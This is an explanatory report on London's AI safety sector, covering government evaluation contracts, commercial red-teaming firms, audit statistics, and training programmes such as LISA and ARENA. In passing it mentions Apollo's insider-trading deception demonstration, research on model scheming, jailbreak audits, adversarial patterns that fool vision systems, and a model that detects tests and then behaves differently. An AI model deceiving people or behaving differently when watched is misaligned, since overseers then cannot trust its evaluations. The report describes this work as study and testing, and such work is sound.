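A published list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to criminals until the developer fixes the weakness, and a test of dangerous abilities loses its value once its answers are online. The order form for Faculty's survey leaves publication to the government's standard terms, so Faculty could not freely publish its survey of weaknesses. Those terms generally require suppliers to keep a customer's confidential information secret and to get approval before publicising a contract.

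Suppliers have still published some of their work for the government. Apollo developed its insider-trading experiment as a demonstration for the Bletchley Park summit and released the accompanying paper, which a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference accepted. CLTR published a full report on the monitoring that AISI's grant paid for. Research on a general problem, which grants tend to suit, is easier to release than a list of flaws in a named product.

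A group can also be stricter than its customer about sharing its work. Under its 2025 rules, Apollo Research puts every new project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff have to make the case for sharing it more widely. It also refuses work that would lead to its results being misrepresented, so it could turn down a department that wanted to quote a reassuring score without the warnings. That rule does not give Apollo a right to publish the score.

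### Income, access and dependence

A government contract gives a small organisation income that doesn't come from donors or AI companies. Working with the Taskforce also gave Apollo an audience. Within six months of launching, Apollo attended the Bletchley Park summit, where senior decision-makers saw its demonstration. In June 2023, several large AI companies promised the Taskforce early access to their models, so a group that works with officials may get to examine systems it could not otherwise reach.

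The income is unreliable, however. Faculty's three contracts lasted two months, three months and less than five months. A company with 400 employees can move people to another client when a contract ends, but Apollo was small and had no large consulting business to fall back on. Government budgets add to the problem. According to the order form for the hacking tests, on Contracts Finder (2024), delays had pushed the work towards a new financial year for which the department had no approved budget, so it added a clause that let either side end the contract on 31 March 2025 with a month's notice. The work continued until September, but during the first months of the contract Rethink Priorities could not have safely promised anyone a job beyond the spring.

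It is harder to establish whether government money discourages criticism, because a supplier that keeps quiet leaves no evidence. Faculty has the strongest reason to be cautious. AISI might welcome bad news about a model, but Faculty also sells to ministries that want to use AI, and those contracts are worth far more to it than the safety work.

Government money does not seem to have stopped everyone involved from criticising their partners. CLTR accepted an AISI grant but has publicly complained that ministers lack the powers to deal with an AI emergency. Twelve AISI researchers have attacked the methods of a field that includes Apollo, their own partner. In October 2025 AISI also hired SaferAI, a Paris organisation, to review its methods of assessing risk, under a contract worth £63,543 (Find a Tender, 2025). AISI chose SaferAI without a competition, which somewhat weakens the exercise,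 but it would not have needed to commission a review if it had wanted only praise.

Personal ties are unavoidable in such a small field. When Hogarth, an investor in Conjecture, took charge of the Taskforce in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The Taskforce quickly hired people who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and it partnered with both organisations. Paul Christiano, who sat on its advisory board, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, was another partner. These people knew better than most civil servants which groups were competent, but they were also likely to think well of tests that resembled their own.

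The Taskforce answered that the department's normal rules applied. Its appointees had to follow the conflict-of-interest policy while they served and, after they left, the business appointment rules, which restrict the jobs that former officials may take. Its report did not list who would stand aside from which decisions. Some newer contract notices record whether officials have assessed conflicts of interest. A 2026 entry on Find a Tender records only "Yes", with no details of any conflicts found or how officials dealt with them.

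### Changes since the 2024 election

The Conservative government created the Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Labour, which took office in July 2024, kept the institute that grew out of it and continued to buy work from outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI and previously led OpenAI's governance team.

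The main policy change was one of emphasis. On 14 February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. The renamed UK AI Security Institute welcomed a "clearer, more focused remit" in its review of the year. But the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the social effects of AI, interpreted the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned that such systems could themselves endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. Faculty's mixture of safety and defence work looks less unusual now that its customer also has a defence partner.

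The new emphasis also shows in what the institute buys. Under a £348,959 contract running from January to July 2026, it paid for methods of spotting risks that arise when power, water and other essential services start to rely on advanced AI (Contracts Finder, 2026).

Officials have also tried to create more suppliers. In December 2024 the department hired the consultancy Capgemini for £1.875 million to help AISI find and work with developers of evaluations, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Faculty's first two contracts, the Trail of Bits contract, and the early Rethink Priorities contract were all direct awards made before the election. The 18 bids of July 2025 suggest either that the field had grown a lot in eighteen months or that officials had underestimated it before. The £5 million on offer was also more than two and a half times the combined value of Faculty's three contracts.

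This doesn't show how much more the government spends on independent groups overall. Each notice gives the value of one contract, which may end early or run over, and some of the largest sums go to other kinds of organisation. The 2026 entry with the conflicts assessment is a four-year, £10.5 million contract for a Centre for AI Measurement. It went to the National Physical Laboratory, a public body in Teddington, and officials again argued that no other supplier could do the work.

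Direct awards have become easier to spot early. In June 2026 the department gave Avella Security a short contract to continue supporting AISI's work. Find Tender's *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services* (2026) lists a transparency notice on 16 June, an award notice on 22 June and the contract details on 6 July. By contrast, in 2023 the department published its first contract with Faculty on 4 October, when the work was about half finished.

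## London companies that sell AI testing, interpretability and red-teaming

Faculty did its safety work alongside a much larger consulting business. Several smaller London companies specialize in checking AI systems, and most of their customers are firms that use AI rather than train frontier models.

### Five companies and their products

Advai began by breaking image-recognition systems for the armed forces. From 2020 a Ministry of Defence innovation fund paid it to develop attacks on AI and defences against them. One project produced printed patterns that confuse computer vision but can look ordinary to a person. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, said the patterns might make a drone mistake a van for a tree, according to the UK government's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*.

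Advai, which still has a London address, now also sells to companies and civilian agencies. Its software runs automated attacks on a customer's model and records where the model fails. Advai offered this on a government purchasing website for £30,000 per licence per month, along with bias tests and monitoring after launch. Mindgard and Holistic AI both sell red-teaming too, although Advai claims in its listing that stress testing and red-teaming of AI have no known market equivalents.

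A test can show when a system becomes unreliable, not just whether it passes or fails. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* distinguishes failures that a person could predict, such as a camera system struggling in fog, from those caused by a tiny, unexpected change. If the camera becomes unreliable beyond a certain density of fog, its owner can have a human guard take over at that point.

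The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, hired Advai in September 2025 for £280,560 to support a service that helps firms work out how to evaluate AI before they launch it, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Support* (2025). Advai also helped the Ministry of Defence build a platform on which suppliers can demonstrate their models on military tasks, according to the UK government's *Launching the AI Model Arena*. In December 2025 the ministry gave Advai a contract for data science but gave one for AI assurance, Advai's own field, to the accountancy firm Deloitte, according to Find a Tender.

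Peter Garraghan and two colleagues founded Mindgard in 2022 at Lancaster University, in the north of England. The company was in London by the time it raised £3 million the next year, according to UKTN's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard gets £3m for AI security tools* (2023). Its software attacks a running AI system using a library of known threats. Many of the weaknesses it looks for show up only in how the model responds, so reading the source code would miss them.

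Mindgard has customers in finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming and healthcare, and has found security flaws in ChatGPT and the coding tools Cursor and Google Antigravity, according to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*. Finding these flaws is better evidence of Mindgard's skill than having customers, because a developer can reproduce a flaw and fix it, but it doesn't show how many other flaws Mindgard missed.

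Holistic AI is closer to a compliance business. Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama started it at University College London in 2020. Its software helps a company list all the AI it uses, including tools that employees adopted without permission, then assess its risks and check whether it complies with regulations. Holistic AI also sells red-teaming and audits. It claims Unilever, Siemens and Starling Bank as users, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Mozilla Ventures, part of the organisation behind the Firefox browser, has invested in it.

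Holistic AI was based in Soho and had between 21 and 100 employees, according to *Holistic AI*, a recruitment profile on Welcome to the Jungle. By September 2026 AI Magazine gave its headquarters as California, without explaining the change. Mindgard opened in Boston to enter the North American market after a Boston investor led an $8 million funding round, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises $8M to revolutionise AI security*. Digital Watch's *Mindgard secures funding to tackle AI vulnerabilities* reported that the company then had 15 staff and planned to keep research and engineering in London. Mindgard raised another $30 million in August 2026, and *Mindgard raises USD $30 million to boost AI security* (Bacudo, 2026) gave its headquarters as Boston and London.

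Conscium tests AI agents in something like a video game. Other AI characters act out a story around the agent to find out whether it can do the job its owner wants done, according to Startups Magazine. An agent meant to handle refunds might face a customer who invents a bereavement to get round the rules. Daniel Hulme, who had sold an earlier AI business to the advertising group WPP, founded Conscium in London in 2024 with several colleagues. The company also studies whether machines could become conscious. One of its partners is the British IT supplier Exponential-e, which hopes to use Conscium's expertise to help its customers deploy agents. Hulme advises Exponential-e, so the partnership is weak evidence of outside demand.

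Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs with Jugal Patel in 2023 to sell interpretability. She had earlier helped to discover "glitch tokens", strings in a language model's vocabulary that make it behave erratically. Leap Labs announced a "universal interpretability engine" that would take any model, ideally with its training data, and explain in readable form what the model had learned. *Seed funding for a new AI interpretability research organization*, a summary of an early grant to Rumbelow, describes a plan for commercial products to pay for long-term research. Open Philanthropy also gave $230,000.

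The company has stayed small and changed its market. *Leap Labs*, a page by the investor Speedinvest, lists at most ten employees and describes the product as automated data exploration for scientists. The product still uses interpretability, but customers want to learn about the data, such as which measurements predict a disease, rather than whether an AI system is safe. Rumbelow stayed connected to safety research by co-authoring *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

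### An assurance job from requirement to report

Customers seldom publish the reports they buy. HVM Catapult's *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026) is an exception, with six case studies from a national network of manufacturing research centres. The case studies show what this kind of work involves, though none comes from a London start-up.

One concerned a mobile robot for inspecting sites such as railways and building works. The operator types a command in ordinary English, and a language model turns it into instructions for the robot. The job went roughly like this:

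1. **Requirement.** The robot had to obey valid commands, respond consistently, cope with unclear wording and refuse nonsense. A mistake could injure someone or stop work that costs thousands of pounds an hour.
2. **Test set.** The engineers gave the system commands of each kind. A valid one might be "photograph the north wall", an unclear one "have a look over there", and an invalid one "inspect last Tuesday".
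3. **Scoring.** They counted how often the system responded correctly.
4. **Report.** They gave each result a verdict and recommended changes.

| What they tested | Correct | Failure rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid commands | 88% | 12% | Monitor |
| Consistency under varied conditions | 65% | 35% | Address |
| Unclear or unusual wording | 17% | 83% | Address |
| Rejecting invalid commands | 81% | 19% | Monitor |

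The engineers concluded that the robot was not ready for safety-critical work. They recommended that a person approve every command, and that the developers raise both the robot's consistency and its rate of rejecting invalid commands above 95 per cent.

The published report also has weaknesses that a buyer should look for. It recommends reducing a "35% error rate in valid commands", but that figure comes from the consistency test, and the error rate for valid commands was 12 per cent. It also omits the number of commands in each test. A score of 81 per cent could mean 13 correct refusals out of 16, in which case the true rate could plausibly be from 54 to 96 per cent. If it means 81 out of 100, the plausible range is 72 to 88 per cent, and the engineers can be confident that the robot misses the target.

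A summary score can also hide a serious fault. Another case study tested a camera system that checks whether bolts are in place on aerospace and defence equipment. The system scored 81 per cent for working consistently in different conditions, but its performance fell by 83 per cent in bright light and by 98 per cent on images of normal sharpness.

### What a perfect score proves

A test with no failures still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, independently of its other answers. The probability that it gets through n trials without one is

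(1 − p)ⁿ

A chatbot that fails once in every hundred conversations would pass a 300-question test about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A tester who has seen 300 clean answers can rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. At 10,000 conversations a day, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 100 harmful answers daily.

If a test finds no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring that limit down to 0.1 per cent, the tester needs about 3,000 answers without a failure.

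In its best-known audit, Holistic AI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and asked in its headline whether this was the most secure model yet. Fortune (2025) reported the audit as an exclusive. The *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* records no unsafe answers in 237 from Claude and one in 237 from OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Claude's result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.3 per cent. The comparison is almost no evidence that Claude is safer than GPT-4.5, because two equally safe models that gave one unsafe answer between them would show the same difference.

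The arithmetic also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones the system will get in use. Attackers break this assumption because they keep trying questions until one works and then repeat it. Three months after Holistic AI's audit, Lakera, another testing company, used different attacks on the same model and did find weaknesses. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report* (2025) gave the model a risk score of 0 in its strongest category but 56.7 in its weakest.

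Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* warns that its attacks may not cover every real-world situation, especially as attackers' methods change. A description of another Advai job, published by the OECD, says that the customer must repeat the assessment whenever the model or its data changes, and that making a system harder to fool may make it less accurate in ordinary use.

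### Who wants the tests

Much of the demand comes from organisations that already have to prove their systems work. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, names the defence, finance, health, justice and education sectors. It also reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before funding a company, and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover.

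Procurement matters because most organisations buy their AI from someone else. A hospital can't inspect how a supplier trained its model, but it can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier provides test results. The Ministry of Defence has the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that the ministry help a trusted assurance market grow, because telling whether an AI system works as intended takes specialist judgement.

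Security teams buy because they have more immediate concerns. Intertek, a large testing company, describes attacking an AI application for a British government customer that held a lot of sensitive data and was worried about jailbreaks, leaks of personal information, and the application exceeding its permissions. Agents have made that last concern more pressing, and new companies have appeared to address it. Geordie sells software for overseeing agents. Two former executives of the security firm Darktrace and a former engineering director at Snyk founded it in early 2025. By May 2026 it had 37 employees in London and New York and expected to have about 50 within three months, according to Fortune (2026).

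The European Union's AI Act adds to the demand because it applies to British companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Developers of software that the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants, have to show that their systems are accurate, robust and secure. But many of them can assess their own compliance, so the Act increases sales of testing software and advice more than sales of independent audits.

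### The size of the market and the government's plan

Britain had at least 524 companies providing AI assurance in 2024, and they added about £1.01 billion to the economy, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Only 84 of them specialised in it, up from 17 in a 2023 count, and accounted for about £360 million, according to BCS, the professional body for computing. Most of the companies therefore provide assurance alongside other work.

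The government thinks the total could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if it can remove the barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. An earlier projection for 2035 was £6.53 billion. The new estimate is nearly three times as high but has the same starting figure, so it is better treated as an ambition than as a forecast.

The government says in its roadmap that none of the existing certificates for competence in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. It adds that customers often withhold information that testers need, either to protect trade secrets or because they don't know what they can safely share. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

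Ministers considered three remedies: certifying individual professionals, certifying testing processes, or accrediting whole firms. They chose to start with professionals because good practice was still changing, and certifying a process might suggest a consensus that did not exist. A consortium chaired by BCS began work in June 2026. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills different jobs require, and work out what information testers need from customers. A certificate for auditors may follow.

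UKAS has announced that it is preparing to accredit the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling AI risks, but a hurried buyer could easily mistake it for proof that a particular chatbot is safe.

### Extreme risks or ordinary product failures?

Commercial testing could help prevent a catastrophe. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from revealing account details has something in common with one that stops it from explaining how to make a pathogen, so a company that is good at defeating the first may be able to test the second. Advai's history partly supports this. Its early work on image recognition prepared it to test language models, and the Frontier AI Taskforce hired it in 2023. The flaws that Mindgard found in coding tools also matter beyond the companies that use them,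 because criminals could exploit an agent with access to a programmer's computer, and a misaligned agent might use the same weaknesses.

A commercial market also trains testers and gets customers used to requiring tests. If hospitals and banks routinely refuse untested systems, a government that later wants to make tests compulsory for frontier models will have professional testers to call on.

The main counterargument is that a bank has little reason to pay for tests of harms that fall mostly on other people. It pays to stop its chatbot leaking customers' details because a leak would lose it money and customers. But if the model behind the chatbot helped someone build a weapon, the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm. The bank also sees only the finished product, not the training records and unreleased models that OpenAI agreed to show Apollo Research.

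The statistics are also less helpful for extreme risks. An error rate of up to 1 per cent may be tolerable for questions about opening hours, but a tester using the same method would need about three million trials without a disaster to show that one happens less than once in a million uses. Even then, a model that detected the test could behave differently afterwards.

Assurance might increase some risks by encouraging organisations to use AI in more important places. Faster adoption is an explicit aim of the government's roadmap. Whether that is dangerous depends on how good the tests are, since a good test may also delay a launch, as one should have done with the inspection robot. Interpretability research could also make models more capable, and Conjecture was secretive because of this worry. Rumbelow acknowledged the risk when Leap Labs launched, but expected the gain in safety to be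 larger.

Public evidence suggests that these companies mainly reduce ordinary product failures. Their reports cover leaks, errors, bias and misuse. Leap Labs began with safety grants but found its market in scientific data. One reader of Leap Labs' announcement first assumed that one point in it directly concerned existential safety, and was confused to find that it did not. Preventing ordinary failures is still worthwhile, and the work on agents and safeguards overlaps with preventing worse ones.

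The British government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is for new ways of testing highly capable AI systems, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). Ordinary customers are unlikely to buy this kind of work. The fund is about half the amount Mindgard raised from investors in August 2026 alone.

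## The London Initiative for Safe AI, shared offices and training programmes

Leap Labs spent its first years at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), alongside Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact. LISA opened in September 2023 and within months was also hosting training programmes, including ARENA, LASR Labs and the London extension of the Berkeley programme MATS.

LISA's founders thought people were getting stuck between training and work. Fox and colleagues wrote that many strong graduates of MATS and relevant doctorates struggled to find work in AI safety because there were so few jobs. Some carried on alone, which the founders thought made them less productive. A lone researcher has no colleagues to criticise new ideas or help with software problems, and will find it hard to recruit a co-founder without a large network.

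A shared office reduces isolation more than it relieves the shortage of jobs. It creates jobs only indirectly, when its tenants grow or people who met there start something new. LISA also planned annual fellowships to support some researchers directly.

### Who gets a desk

LISA gives residents a desk they can use at any hour, lunch and dinner, and help with visas, housing and administration. It also organises talks. Early speakers included Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, tenants emphasise the meals and chance meetings more than the desks. BlueDot, for example, found extra teachers in the building at the last minute for workshops with the British government. LISA collected these accounts to promote itself, so they leave out anyone who was unhappy there.

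When LISA launched, an advisory board of tenants' leaders, including Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn and Leap Labs' Jessica Rumbelow, helped decide whom to admit. It considered applicants' research, their commitment to LISA's mission and their "cultural fit". Most residents needed a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. The board's members could judge technical work well, but an applicant who thought Apollo's whole approach was mistaken would have needed the approval of a board that included Apollo's chief executive. LISA said it would guard against groupthink by supporting many different lines of research and expecting some to fail.

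Short-term visitors paid nothing. Long-term residents paid different rates depending on their circumstances, and LISA encouraged people to apply even if they could not afford to pay.

An early version of LISA's membership rules had four categories, including one for individual residents. A later version, *Membership overview*, has only two. Visiting members can book a shared desk, an option intended partly for people who normally work elsewhere. Organisations can reserve fixed desks and private offices and run programmes in the building. A researcher with no employer, among those the centre was meant to help, therefore seems to need an organisation to get a permanent desk. LISA can also withdraw anyone's membership at its "complete discretion", including that of a single employee of a tenant.

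### Leadership, money and a much larger building

By early 2025 LISA had five full-time staff. It housed Apollo, BlueDot, six programmes and individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. Mike Brozowski, the operations director, and James Fox, the research director, ran LISA until early 2025, when it advertised for its first chief executive at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000. Krzysztof Bar now has the job.

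LISA became a registered charity in January 2025 under its legal name, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*. Its purposes are to advance education in AI safety and to protect the public's safety and health by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* names six trustees, chaired by the barrister Charles Ciumei. The others include the leaders of two American organisations, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI. MATS also uses the building, so Kidd has an interest in any decision about what MATS pays.

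Most of LISA's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) announced £1,268,000 for general support in March 2025 and lists two earlier grants, of £640,000 and £563,600. Open Philanthropy also gave $237,000, bringing the total for the four grants to about $3.4 million. LISA wanted its new chief executive to find more donors and other income, and said that experience with sources such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and government schemes would be useful.

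In December 2026 LISA agreed to lease 82,000 square feet on six floors of a new building at King's Cross, and it expects to move in in 2027. This is nearly as much space as the 89,000 square feet OpenAI took nearby, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026). Bar said LISA had outgrown its present office and wanted room for today's organisations "and for the ones that do not exist yet". At a fairly typical 100 to 130 square feet per person, the space would hold 600 to 800 people.

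The article does not mention the rent. Even at £50 a square foot, cheap for a new office in central London, the rent would be £4.1 million a year, more than all four grants combined. LISA will therefore need much more money from tenants or donors, unless it has negotiated an unusually generous lease. If the field grows more slowly than Bar expects, the charity could be left paying for empty floors.

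### ARENA, five weeks of engineering

Callum McDougall founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, to teach people the programming skills that safety research requires. The five-week course starts with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and finish with a project of their own. They work in pairs and report each day on how the pairing went, so that software can match them better.

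About 370 people applied for the course in January and February 2026, and 571 applied for the one that began in May. Only 27 people, fewer than one in twenty applicants, started the May course, and 26 finished it.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* (2025) announced a grant of £817,200 for the programme. ARENA taught 28 people on its fifth course, 27 on its sixth and 29 on its seventh. If the grant paid for only those three courses, it came to about £9,700 a person. The expense includes housing. In the summer of 2026, participants stayed in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes from LISA, in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heatwaves.

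ARENA surveys participants on the first and last days. The summer group's average self-rated confidence in their skills rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 for evaluations and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. They also estimated that they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the material alone. One participant thought the speed mattered less than the fact that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

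The same surveys asked about work. All 29 participants answered in the winter and all 26 in the summer.

| Situation on the last day | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time AI safety job arranged | 0 | 6 |
| Being considered for a job | 4 | 6 |
| Applying, or planning to apply | 24 | 13 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

ARENA acknowledged that all six people with jobs had received their offers before the course began. Of the ten people in a hiring process, three said that this was a direct result of being at ARENA or LISA. So neither course had produced a confirmed full-time job by its final day. The final day is too early to judge a five-week course, since hiring can take months. A survey a year later would be much more informative if most people answered it.

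### LASR Labs, MATS and BlueDot Impact

LASR Labs and MATS are for people who are ready to do research. At LASR Labs, small teams work under an experienced supervisor for about three months and write a paper. MATS pairs each participant with a mentor, and some participants continue their projects through an extension in London or Berkeley. Henry Sleight, who worked for MATS in London, wrote that its first extension group at LISA "would not have been possible" without the office. One member of that group took a job with a LISA tenant, and several others began projects with people they met there.

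MATS has surveyed its former participants, but the results combine London with its other sites. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents from cohorts going back to the first. Participation was voluntary, and successful and engaged alumni are heavily overrepresented, according to the analysis. Percentages from the survey could therefore be fairly accurate for the respondents but far too high for MATS participants as a whole.

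BlueDot Impact works on a much larger scale. It runs introductory courses on AI safety, and in an early testimonial for LISA it counted more than 2,000 graduates "working in major AI companies, top universities and governments". That total is little evidence of the courses' effect, because it includes people who were already civil servants or AI company employees when they enrolled.

### From a course to a research post

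A physicist finishing a doctorate might take a BlueDot course first and then apply to ARENA. Applications for ARENA's summer 2026 course closed on 8 March. A coding test and interviews followed, and ARENA notified successful applicants on 15 April. Teaching ended on 26 June.

The physicist would probably still need some research experience. According to ARENA, its former participants have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal Research (another programme at LISA), and some have become engineers at Apollo, METR and the AI Security Institute. Another three months or more of supervised research would bring the move from physics to most of a year, even if every application succeeded.

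Rumbelow met an ARENA graduate in the office and hired them as Leap Labs' first full-time research employee. LISA had hoped for hires like this, which would probably have been harder if the two had worked in different buildings. But Leap Labs remained tiny, and the larger employers cannot hire every graduate either. ARENA's two courses in the first half of 2026 had 55 participants in total, while Apollo's whole London team numbered about 35.

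ARENA's winter participants rated LISA 9.9 out of 10 as a place to work, and the summer participants rated it 9.4. Four of the summer group complained that the office had become too crowded to concentrate in, though others liked it crowded.

### The London Alignment Workshop

More than 200 researchers, officials and people from industry attended a workshop in London on 2 and 3 March 2026, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by its organiser, FAR.AI. Attendance is a loose measure of the local field, because many speakers came from abroad and many people in London will have missed the workshop. LISA listed more than 120 guests for its own event, a conversation with the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism.

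Of the 34 speakers FAR.AI listed, eight worked at Google DeepMind and four at the AI Security Institute. Only two, Hobbhahn of Apollo and Thomas Clarke of Faculty, came from London companies founded outside the laboratories and government. Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty two weeks later. Much of London's AI safety expertise is in organisations that can pay more than a charity or a start-up.

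The workshop also brought opponents together. Christopher Summerfield of the AI Security Institute repeated the comparison between research on scheming and old experiments on ape language. Hobbhahn proposed studying how training affects scheming, so that developers could recognise dangerous training conditions before releasing a model. Clarke argued that commercial safety work could make AI companies and governments compete to raise standards.

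### What the placement figures cannot show

ARENA looks for people who are likely to pursue AI safety, and advertises mainly where such people already spend time. Eight of the summer group had worked or done research in the field before they arrived. This is a sensible way to choose participants, but many of them would probably have entered AI safety without the course, so their later success does not by itself show that the teaching helped.

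ARENA could roughly estimate its effect by tracking the people who won places but could not attend, eight in the summer and nine in the winter. If they found safety jobs almost as often as those who attended, the course probably made little difference to who entered the field. Seventeen people are too few for a precise answer, and whatever kept them away might also have affected their careers. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a larger comparison group.

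Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and several universities have hired LISA residents. LISA counts a safety job at an AI company as a success because its mission is to make AI safer wherever the work takes place. Small independent groups that lose their best candidates to these companies may disagree.

MATS reported that three people who completed its programme before the winter of 2023–24 described themselves as working on AI capabilities. One was helping start-ups that were meant to improve safety. The other two were at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. One of those two also worked on alignment.

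## Why founders chose London, and why some opened offices in America

LISA's early 2024 launch announcement makes the fullest public case for London. In it, Fox and colleagues called London the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. Many local researchers and engineers wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. The British government had held the first AI safety summit, set up a safety institute and made immigration fairly easy for researchers. Its officials also worked within half an hour of the researchers. Visitors from America and the rest of Europe could use London as a base.

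LISA was looking for members and supporters, so it had a motive to list all of London's advantages and leave out the drawbacks. But the leaders of Apollo Research, Leap Labs and ARENA sat on its advisory board and helped write the announcement, so they presumably agreed with the list. They were explaining why London suited a shared research centre, not why each of them had started an organisation there.

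### What the founders said themselves

Of the founders, Connor Leahy of Conjecture explained the choice of London most clearly. In a 2022 interview, Leahy said that Conjecture had access to European talent that could not come to the United States. Leahy also saw the location as one of several differences from Redwood Research and Anthropic that meant Conjecture's approach might not fail if theirs did. When someone at Shimi's question session asked how the company differed from Redwood, Leahy mentioned London and added, "Not everyone lives out in the Bay".

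Leahy said at the same session that Conjecture strongly encouraged people to work in person, but that some of its staff could not move to London.

Conjecture's launch notice and Apollo's launch post on the EA Forum both give London as the location without explaining why. A few months after founding Apollo, Marius Hobbhahn urged others to start organisations in his essay *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He names London's AI safety hub as a good place to try, along with MATS, a programme in Berkeley, and Lightcone, which ran shared offices there, but he does not argue for one city over another.

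Prospect's *Can we make AI safe*, a profile from autumn 2023, reports that Hobbhahn grew up in Nuremberg and moved to Britain to work on AI safety. That does not explain the choice of London over Berkeley.

### Nearness to AI companies, officials and airports

The AI companies' offices cannot explain why the earliest organisations chose London. Longview Philanthropy dates from 2018, CLTR from 2019 and Conjecture from March 2022. DeepMind was already in London, but OpenAI did not announce its London office, its first outside the United States, until June 2023, a month after Apollo's launch. The offices could have influenced LISA, which opened in September 2023.

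Apollo was based in London and had no San Francisco office when it tested OpenAI's models in 2024 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This suggests that working near the companies isn't essential, even for the groups that depend on them most. Since LISA made its case for London, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in other cities, including Tokyo, so London is less unusual in having them.

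The British government's presence explains the choice of London much better for some organisations than for others. ControlAI needs to meet MPs and CLTR needs to meet officials, so both have good reason to be near Westminster, whether or not their founders compared cities. A research company can do most of its work without meeting a minister. Conjecture also began more than a year before the government created the Frontier AI Taskforce, so neither the Taskforce nor the institute that grew out of it can have drawn Conjecture to London. Apollo launched the month after the government announced the Taskforce, so its founders must already have been planning the organisation when the announcement came.

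Government work probably did more to keep Apollo in London than to bring it there, because its contract with AISI and its part in the Bletchley Park summit both came after it launched. Similarly, the US government's interest has since led Apollo to plan a Washington office.

Good travel links are the weakest of LISA's reasons, because Paris and Amsterdam also have large airports and neither had a comparable group of AI safety organisations in 2023. Such links may help a centre that already has organisations to visit. They make it easy for a researcher from Boston or Zurich to spend a week in London, and LISA has desks for these visitors.

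### The supply of researchers

London had plenty of able people to hire. Hobbhahn wrote in the 2023 essay that Apollo's first hiring round had attracted many more good candidates than it could employ, and that the applicants could probably have staffed "a handful of new orgs". Leahy had similarly said that about one in three applications in Conjecture's first hiring round was really good. ARENA still rejects more than 95% of its applicants.

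This shows that a founder could build a team in London, but not that it was easier there than in California. Hobbhahn roughly guessed that the whole field had two to twenty times as many capable people as jobs, depending on the standard. He based this partly on the number of good people whom American organisations and training programmes had turned down. A founder in Berkeley would therefore have had plenty of applicants too.

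London's particular advantage would have to be people available only there. LISA said such people existed, and Leahy said Conjecture could hire them. To find out how much they mattered, someone would need to ask these organisations' staff whether they had wanted to work in America and what had stopped them.

### British and American visas in 2026

A researcher with a strong record can apply for Britain's Global Talent visa without a job offer, though a recognised body usually has to endorse the application. Others can use the Skilled Worker visa, which requires an employer with a sponsor's licence and a salary above a set threshold.

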